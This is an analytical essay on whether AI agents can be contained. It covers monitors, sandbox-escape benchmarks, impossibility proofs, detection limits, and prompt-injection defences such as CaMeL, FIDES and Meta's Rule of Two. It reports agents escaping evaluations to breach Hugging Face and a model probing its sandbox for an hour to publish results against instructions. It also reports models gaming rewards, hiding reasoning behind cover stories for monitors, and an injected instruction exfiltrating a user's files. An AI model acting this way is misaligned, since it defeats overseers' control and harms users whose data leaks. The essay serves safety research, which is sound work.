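The test most relevant to containment came after the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of isolated evaluations and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the auto-review system the company uses in products would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions in a set of recorded runs from the incident. It does not give the share that the system would have missed. OpenAI also found that the monitor of agents' reasoning it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither safeguard was running on those evaluations at the time.

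A day's warning would have been very useful, but a test on recordings is weaker evidence than a live test. By August, OpenAI knew what had happened, and it says it used that knowledge to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. The monitor's results on that incident are therefore a less reliable guide to how it would do on the next one, which may look different. The test also can't measure false alarms, since the recordings were chosen because something went wrong and a monitor that flagged every action would get a perfect score on them.

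A recording also cannot show what would have happened after the alert. A live agent might have stopped when blocked or tried something else, and the staff might have misread the alert. Such a misreading is plausible because one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled the later security response did not understand what it meant. Running the agent again, as OpenAI did in its July test, captures some of its reactions. But the agent does not behave exactly the same way each time, so a harmful action may happen not to appear in the new run.

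Evidence from live use is more limited. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. The comparison avoids the problem of hindsight because the employees and the monitor worked independently. But it tests the monitor only against what employees happened to notice, and both employees and the monitor are likely to miss subtle misconduct.

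The coverage of monitoring may matter as much as its accuracy. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. During those weeks, its agents were breaking into Hugging Face from evaluations that the monitors did not cover. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, which may have critical hacking ability, it monitors all use with tools. Raftari recounts a similar gap at Anthropic, which at first missed an incident because its retrospective review had left out some sessions.

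### Whether the two kinds of control fail together

Supporters of enforced boundaries reply that a monitor will miss some harmful actions and also stop legitimate work. Because harmful actions are rare, most of the alarms staff receive can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, as a calculation below illustrates. Under OpenAI's rule, each unresolved false alarm halts a run. OpenAI made the first version of its sequence monitor deliberately conservative. It has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. Raising the threshold for an alarm normally lets more harm through, so this claim holds only if the monitor has become better at distinguishing harmful actions from legitimate ones.

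Using one model to judge another is also risky, because the reviewer reads material that the agent or an attacker may have written, and that material can mislead it, as NVIDIA's testers found. Reliance on model reviewers will probably grow, because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

The usual reply is that boundaries and reviewers fail for different reasons. In the phishing exercise, the model did not recognize the request as suspicious, but an egress control would have stopped the credentials from leaving. In the token case, the scanner failed, but the session record clearly showed what the agent was doing. A convincing story does not add a destination to an allow-list, and an attack that exploits a sandbox flaw can still look suspicious to a reviewer. If a boundary fails with probability *b*, the reviewer misses the result with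 probability *q*, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability *b × q*. If *b* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *q* is 17%, that probability is 0.34%.

OpenAI draws this lesson in its technical report, which calls for overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to defeat them all at once. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as one layered defence from training to deployment.

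The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, and Raftari warns that layers relying on the same service or credential can fail together. The paper proposes scoring a whole system by its weakest part, *A = min(b₁, …, bₙ)*, where each *b* here measures how far one part can be trusted. It also recommends keeping the logs and the stop mechanism on infrastructure that the agent cannot reach, since an agent that controls the machine could otherwise disable both.

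A strong boundary can also hinder monitoring. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. The reason was that the virtual machine containing Claude also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

How an operator joins the two controls therefore matters. In Claude Code, one mistaken decision to run a command outside the sandbox removes the boundary as well. Raftari's rule for approving an action *a* avoids this:

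*Allow(a) = [a is in scope] × [its target is on the allow-list] × [risk(a) < τ] × [the authorisation is still valid]*

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a single 0 blocks the action. The reviewer's judgement sets the risk score, which the rule compares with a threshold *τ*. The reviewer can therefore veto an action that the boundary permits, but cannot approve one that the boundary forbids. If the reviewer is fooled, the operator has only the boundary to rely on, and if it is too cautious, the agent gets less done.

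## The case that no boundary will hold an agent that is both capable and useful

Some researchers doubt that any combination of boundaries and reviewers can contain an agent much more capable than its operators. They made most of the argument between about 2011 and 2021, before companies routinely gave AI models shells and browsers. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds. Today's agents are not superintelligent, but their operators give them far more access than these researchers had in mind.

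### From usefulness to escape

The most restricted AI that could still be useful is an "Oracle", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even an Oracle would be hard to control, because it affects the world through the people who read its answers and act on them. If it had harmful aims and enough skill, it could pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or give advice whose consequences the reader did not foresee.

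The sceptical argument generalises this in three steps:

1. A useful agent must affect the world.
2. Every effect the operator permits is a channel that the agent could use for something else.
3. A more capable agent finds more uses for each channel.

The first step of the argument, that a useful agent must produce output, is hard to dispute. A model with no output would be safe but worthless, and Lampson had already judged total isolation impractical for ordinary programs. A programming agent, for example, must at least hand over code that somebody will run.

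The second step covers more than the agent's intended output. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warn that a system might convey messages through its power consumption or inside the images it produces. The person who receives such a message may be untrained and may not realise that a simple action, such as plugging in a device, matters.

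For the third step, Babcock and colleagues match an agent's abilities to the ways it might escape. A system that plans and hacks well might escape through software flaws, one with strong technical ability might find physical side effects that nobody had considered, and one that manipulates people well might persuade somebody to let it out. The harm an agent could do through permitted channels can therefore grow even if the operator keeps the list of those channels fixed.

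The sceptics argue that a useful agent needs at least one permitted channel, and that the more capable the agent is, the more harmful outcomes it could bring about through the channels it has. But the set of possible harms can keep growing without ever including every harm. An AI that may answer only ten yes-or-no questions can send just 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages, however intelligent it is. Ten such answers are too few to carry a computer program or a long attempt at persuasion. A single wrong answer could still do great harm if the question were whether a damaged reactor is safe to restart. With such a narrow channel, the danger depends mostly on what people do with the answers.

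Sceptics often cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a person played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Babcock and colleagues take the experiment as a reason to think that human weakness makes containment difficult, but they call such studies informal. They also point out that only a few people need to deal directly with a confined AI, so an organisation can screen and train them. But those people would still face any trickery the AI could devise.

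### Whether more capable agents do find more ways out

In 2017 the third step was mostly speculation, but researchers can now test part of it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested agents on 18 tasks. In each, the agent had to escape from a container in which the researchers had planted a known type of weakness. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped was still confined.

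Marchand and colleagues report a 56% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. Part of the difference may be due to token limits, which were up to 100 million per attempt for the newer models and only 2.5 million for the older ones. The conditions also favoured the agents. They knew that escape was the goal, nobody was trying to detect them, and they did not have to break the virtual machine. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts the sandbox crashed, which in real use would have cut the agent off and probably alerted someone.

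While developing the test, the researchers had to close four unintended routes to the goal that agents had found. This smaller finding is closer to what the sceptics had in mind, because the people who designed the containers had thought specifically about escape and still overlooked those routes.

Persistence can matter as much as skill. The long-running OpenAI model described above had instructions to post its results only in the company's Slack, but its benchmark's rules called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the case in his newsletter thezvi, expects smarter models to find many more surprising ways out even after developers close the known ones. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but not as a lasting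 solution for a model that keeps trying to get out.

His forecast assumes that there are always more exits to find. This is reasonable for large, complicated sandboxes. Babcock and colleagues found that each of the main sandboxing and virtualisation products of their day had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. The assumption is weaker for a small boundary with few functions, because each repair removes a larger share of what is left to attack.

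### A proof from the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible, not just difficult. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Running the program and waiting doesn't always answer the question, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

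The proof divides containment into two functions. *Harm(R, D)* takes a program *R* and its input *D*, and reports whether running them would harm people. *Control(R, D)* blocks the run if *Harm* returns "true" and allows it otherwise. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written *Harm*, and that it always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone.
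3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has stopped, does something that harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* stops, and never gets that far if *T* runs forever. Therefore

*Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true ⇔ T halts on I*

5. Anyone with *Harm* could now solve the halting problem for every program. Since nobody can do that, *Harm* cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer could run, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. Because *Control* depends on *Harm*, no procedure can contain such a machine in the sense they define.

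### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it sets a higher standard than an operator needs. Under its definition, a successful control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. An operator may accept a control that sometimes refuses harmless work. A rule that refuses everything, for instance, is trivial to compute and never lets harm through. More useful controls can allow only the runs they can show to be safe. By the theorem, any such control that never allows a harmful run must refuse some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't establish how many, or whether anyone would need them.

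Designers can also restrict the programs to the limited classes for which formal verification works. Engineers use this method to prove mathematically that a program has a required property, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these limits would rule out the problems people want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but the theorem does not prove this judgement about usefulness.

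Most of the controls examined here restrict actions instead, which requires no prediction. The base-and-bound register described earlier refuses an address outside its range whatever the program is computing. The proof also relies on isolation when it treats *T* as harmless because *T* cannot reach the outside world. If a sandbox removed every harmful operation, *HaltHarm* could not carry out its last step and the proof would no longer apply. A sceptic would then have to argue that every useful set of permissions includes harmful combinations. That is plausible, but it repeats the earlier argument about channels and needs evidence about real agents and permissions.

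If the operator limits the number of steps an agent may take, the agent always stops, so the halting problem does not arise. Predicting whether the agent will do harm within those steps is still difficult, but mainly because the outside world is complicated and includes people.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident for practical purposes that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because a superintelligence, unlike a phone app, might look for ways around its restrictions.

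They also accept that approximate methods might leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many decisions the control makes and how much harm a mistake would do. The formula used earlier for a monitor's misses gives a control with an error rate of one in a million about a 9.5% chance of at least one error in 100,000 decisions. Many businesses would accept that risk if the error would only spoil a file, but hardly anyone would accept it if the error could cause a catastrophe. A capable agent might also search for the cases that the control gets wrong, which would raise the risk above this estimate.

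Other impossibility claims also depend on a demanding standard. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that "complete control" is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Yampolskiy (2022), in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*, argues that advanced AI cannot be "fully controlled". An employer can keep an employee out of the payroll system without full predictability or total obedience. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues described the simulations that strict containment requires as "infeasible" in the abstract of a 2016 version of the halting-problem paper with the same title, and as "impossible" in the 2021 abstract.

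### What the sceptics recommended

Several researchers who doubted that containment could last still wanted to use it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol for confining an AI more securely, which "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. He suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as saying that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances".

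Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy gave containment a more temporary purpose. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they expected prudent research teams to test an AGI thoroughly before using it, since accidents and defects could make it a security risk. In their 2017 guidelines, they wrote that containment is not a long-term solution. It is meant to let developers test a system safely while they work on more robust properties, such as a grasp of what people value and a willingness to let its makers correct it. Such a boundary would have to hold only for the length of a test, but it would also have to protect the test itself, because an unsafe system might fake good results to get out.

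For this reason, Babcock and colleagues did not think it enough to disconnect the computers from the internet, as OpenAI now does for some training. A confined system could still tamper with the test, the monitoring or the hardware. They sorted containment measures by what developers would have to give up:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little effort or inconvenience | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
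| Medium | Modest, within the same order of magnitude | Live outside supervision, specialised hardware, no memory of the researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed and function | A few yes-or-no answers, computing on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Nearly all the infrastructure controls that companies now use for agents would count as light containment. Babcock and colleagues thought that light containment would reduce escapes by weaker systems but was unlikely to hold a superintelligence. They also expected competition to make heavy containment impractical, because any developer who adopted it would fall behind. They advised combining several different mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not free the system, and detecting escape attempts early enough to shut the system down.

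The guidelines called the detectors tripwires and described two kinds. Technical tripwires respond to facts about a program's execution, such as code running where it should not. Semantic tripwires respond to the content of the system's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. In 2017 the guidelines considered it too early to design the content of semantic tripwires, since nobody knew how an AGI would work. OpenAI's probes and its monitors of agents' reasoning are attempts at something like semantic tripwires. The guidelines also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

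### Staff doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the leading AI companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

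The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that training by reward makes models better at gaming the reward, including by getting around safety restrictions when that raises the score. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever monitors it. This affects the case for action monitoring, because monitors will have less evidence if newer models are less open in their reasoning than the agents in the July incident were. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

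These accounts are good evidence that well-informed people are worried, but weaker evidence about whether boundaries hold. The sources are anonymous, and the report does not describe the tests, the access the models had or the controls that failed. "Contain or control" could cover a model that leaves its sandbox or one that misbehaves inside it, and the two call for different remedies. Some of the insiders believe the problem is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models.

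Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing the models, but they would still run on the company's own systems, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said. The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both replies address the pace of development but not whether either company can contain the models it already has.

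Capable agents have repeatedly escaped from boundaries that competent people built, so there is now plenty of evidence that they are hard to contain. But nobody has shown that containing a useful one is impossible. To show that, someone would have to argue that every set of permissions worth granting includes a way to escape, or to do serious harm without escaping, and that no acceptable restriction would remove it. If containment is only hard, it makes sense for an operator to strengthen isolation and accept a less useful agent. If it is impossible above some level of capability, the operator should not run agents above that level, and the employees who want to stop training have the stronger argument.

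## Whether a rule about permissions and destinations can tell harm from work

A content-agnostic control treats actions alike when they match on every fact it checks, so how well it can tell harm from work depends on which facts those are. In the Claude Cowork leak, for example, the control failed at first and worked after Anthropic added to the facts it checked.

### The leak through an approved address

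In that leak, hidden instructions included a key to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, and the agent sent a user's files to that account. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The allow-list permitted connections to those servers.

Whoever wrote the list presumably meant to let the agent talk to the model. But the same address also offers file storage to anyone with a valid key, and a list of addresses cannot permit one service and refuse the other. This is why Anthropic now calls the allow-list a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations. Allowing a site that accepts uploads from the public gives an agent far more ways to send data out than allowing one that only serves documentation.

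The fix is a filter that checks for the session's own token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

The original control checked only the target *t*, and the repaired one also checks the identity *i*. The attacker's upload had the same target as ordinary traffic but a different identity, so adding identity to the rule was enough to separate them. The leak is therefore weak evidence that rules cannot separate harm from work in principle. But other harmful actions would match ordinary traffic on both target and identity. For example, the filter would let the agent use its own token to store a falsified report in its user's account.

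### The confused deputy

This kind of failure long predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a company directory, so that it could record statistics about its use there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

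Hardy explains why the obvious fixes would not work. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in the company's directory, because some people might have legitimate access to it. Protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare kept adding clauses to its rule for opening files, but each new permission opened a security hole in a previously secure program, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

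Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already had one.

Cowork's agent was a confused deputy too. It had the user's permission to read the folder and used that permission on behalf of an attacker who had none. But an agent is harder to fix than a compiler. The compiler's code determines which output belongs to the customer and which to the company. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of files as one stream of text, and no line of code links its next action to either source. Software around the model would have to track which source led to each action.

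### What a monitor can enforce from one run

A monitor cannot enforce some rules even if it records every step an agent takes. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, including firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems and hardware. These mechanisms have information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do next or would have done with different data.

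Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run separately. There must be a test *p* such that a system obeys the rule exactly when *p(σ)* is true for every run *σ* the system can produce.
2. If the run so far breaks the rule, no later step can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot wait for a correction.
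3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. Access control is one, because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. "No sending after reading a file" is another, and to enforce it a monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. But a monitor cannot enforce a rule that every user must eventually get service, because no matter how long a user has waited, the service might still arrive. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the rule a safety property.

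Even a safety property may be unenforceable in practice. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by distinguishing actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block a connection but cannot stop a deadline from passing.

A ban on harmful purposes does not fit this scheme, because an action's purpose is not a step in the run. When the wholesaler's agent opens a customer's file, the run so far is the same whether the agent will write the report or copy the file for a competitor. If the agent then contacts the competitor, a rule about destinations can stop it. If the harmful run instead matches a permitted one in everything the monitor records, the monitor must allow both or refuse both. A more detailed record might reveal a difference, so the limit depends on the record as well as the rule.

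### Why one log cannot show every leak

Schneider found that bans on information flow, which restrict what someone can infer about secrets from a system's behaviour, fail the first condition. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give an example in *Hyperproperties*. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. It obeys a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the policy. When both systems output 1, their logs are identical, so telling them apart requires knowing what else each could have output.

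Clarkson and Schneider express this difference with sets. An ordinary rule is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and a system obeys it if all its runs are in *P*. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce, so it can set conditions on how the runs relate to each other. One version of the ban on information flow requires that

*for all runs t and t′: if t and t′ start out looking the same to an outsider, they continue to look the same*

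Here, an outsider who can observe only public information must be unable to tell apart two runs that differ only in their secrets. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that no rule about single runs could express. They did not claim this for all information-flow policies because the term has no universally accepted definition.

Operators can still prevent leaks, but only by enforcing a stricter rule than the one they want. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a different policy that rules out such flow, and that the strictest policy allows nothing to run. For instance, "no sending after reading a file" keeps the contents of files from leaving in later messages, but it would also stop the wholesaler's agent from emailing the report.

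A tester could instead run the agent twice with different secrets and compare what an outsider would see. This is difficult with language models because their output varies by chance. Some differences would also be legitimate, since the report is supposed to depend on the customer's file. A ban on all influence would therefore forbid the task, so somebody has to decide which parts of the file may influence which messages.

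### How well any detector could do

An operator might accept a detector that is merely right most of the time. Its performance has a ceiling, which depends on how much the records of harmful and ordinary sessions differ. Let *P* be the probability distribution of records from harmful sessions and *Q* the distribution from ordinary ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to the same set of records:

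*TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|*

A detector flags some set of records *A*. Its detection rate is *P(A)* and its false-alarm rate is *Q(A)*, so it follows from the definition that

*detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)*

The inequality holds for any detector that decides from these records, whether it is a fixed rule or a language model. It also holds for a detector that flags some records at random, because such a detector is an average of deterministic ones.

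Suppose that the only fact on record is the size of each session's outgoing transfers, with these invented frequencies:

| Size of transfers | Ordinary sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small | 60% | 57% |
| Medium | 30% | 28% |
| Large | 10% | 15% |

The distance here is 0.05, from the five-point difference in large transfers. If the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of ordinary sessions, no detector can catch more than 6% of harmful ones. The best detector in this example catches only 1.5%, by flagging one in ten of the sessions with large transfers, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reaching 6% would require a more concentrated difference, such as a type of record that appears in 6% of harmful sessions and only 1% of ordinary ones.

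Even that detector would be hard to use if harmful sessions were rare. If 100 of 100,000 sessions were harmful, it would catch six and raise 999 false alarms, so staff would review about 167 alarms for each harmful session they found. The inequality also applies to blocking. At a distance of 0.05, a rule that stops 90% of harmful sessions must also stop at least 85% of ordinary ones.

The ceiling can rise if the operator records more. If a session has 20 independent steps and the distance is 0.05 for each step, the distance for the whole session can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Real steps are not independent, but this is one reason OpenAI's reviewers look at sequences of actions. An agent that imitates ordinary work lowers the ceiling. If everything the operator records about it looks exactly like ordinary work, the distance is zero and a detector can do no better than flag sessions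 at random. Operators will rarely know the distance for their own logs, because they have few harmful sessions to compare. The inequality is therefore more useful for deciding what to record than for predicting how many attacks a detector will catch.

### Rules that follow the data

Supporters of fixed rules can answer that the record should include where data came from. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along when software copies or combines it. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, the labels most commonly mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. In the simplest version, anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and secret if any piece is secret. A rule can then use the labels *s* as a further fact:

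*d = f(i, p, t, v, m, s)*

This extends content-agnostic control, as defined earlier, by using provenance, but its decisions still do not depend on what the data means or what the action is for.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an information-flow control system from Microsoft. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. FIDES labels everything from that email as untrusted. The policy forbids sending email to outside addresses while the model is working with untrusted text, which blocks the attack without any need to detect it.

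CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, separates the two sources of authority more thoroughly. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the files or messages involved, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns particular values from it, such as an email address. It has no tools.
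3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Whenever the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks the call against a policy that can use this information.

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. Text planted in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. It could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already trusted. CaMeL would probably have stopped the Cowork leak too, because it writes the plan from the user's request alone, which gave no reason for the upload. It would also have labeled the attacker's key as untrusted.

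Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a much simpler rule to a whole session. It lists three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An agent that needs all three can sometimes use them at different times. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

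The wholesaler's agent has all three properties if it reads documentation from the web while it prepares the customer's report. Under Meta's rule, the manager could approve the email before it goes out, or the company could restrict the agent to trusted documentation. The rule is easy to check, but it would equally restrict many sessions in which nobody had planted anything.

### What CaMeL stopped and what it blocked

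Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, a figure its developers have since revised. Two later groups ran CaMeL themselves while testing their own systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the released code on all of AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the banking tasks, both with and without CaMeL's policy checks.

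| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

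With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests, but the policies nearly halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Garby and colleagues say the restrictions were so strict that many tasks became impossible. They also report similar losses for another system, TypeGuard, whose developers observed that many tasks involve flows of data "that no secure policy would admit". Both groups had their own systems to compare with CaMeL, and some of Garby and colleagues' runs under attack did not finish, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

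Most of the protection came from writing the plan before reading the data. Garby and colleagues classified the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attack needed, such as making a payment. These 47 cases are a better test of the policies, because the attacker only has to change the data.

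Careful design can reduce how much legitimate work the rules block. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped all of AgentDojo's attacks. With enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. It completes more tasks because it hides untrusted data from the planning model until the model needs it, so one suspicious email does not restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

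The agent that Garby and colleagues built can also declare an untrusted value trusted, which they call endorsement. With its label checks on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Information-flow rules require decisions like endorsement about which influences to permit, but an over-permissive planner can use endorsement to get around the rules.

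AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. Those that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and most achieved their very low attack rates by being overly defensive.

### What provenance leaves open

Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had, in effect, authorised the agent to obey the file. A rule can forbid payments based on untrusted files, but then the agent cannot do what the user asked. To stop only the fraudulent payment, the software would have to judge whether the request was suspicious, which is action monitoring. CaMeL's developers encountered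 the same case and excluded it from the threats they set out to stop. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

The labels can also mark malicious instructions as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's own message is benign. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the malicious instructions came in the user's message, so CaMeL would have trusted them. A policy that limited who may read the cloud credentials might still have stopped the transfer, but somebody would have had to write it beforehand. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that users must specify and maintain security policies, and he worries about any system that relies on users to think about them.

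Labels that mark data as untrusted can get lost when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent retrieved data that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent correctly treated the data as untrusted. But it then put the data into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The third agent sent the information to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

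Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fixed system completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. These tests used no policies on where data could go, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.

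Flow tracking within a single agent can also have gaps. A program may reveal a secret by not taking a step, and software that updates labels only for the steps that run will not detect this. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, a practical example of the problem with judging information flow from a single run. To address it, they designed a programming language in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that programs without endorsements cannot leak labelled secrets through their results. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

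CaMeL also checks each tool call as it happens, so it cannot easily enforce requirements about the whole task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their system analyses the agent's plan before any tool runs and rejects the plan if any path through it would break the requirement. Schneider's limits do not apply to this check because it examines possible runs before they happen. But the analysis simplifies loops in the plan, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

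A plan fixed in advance protects less when the agent has to respond to what it finds. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that setting, misleading on-screen content got past the defences even when two models cross-checked it.

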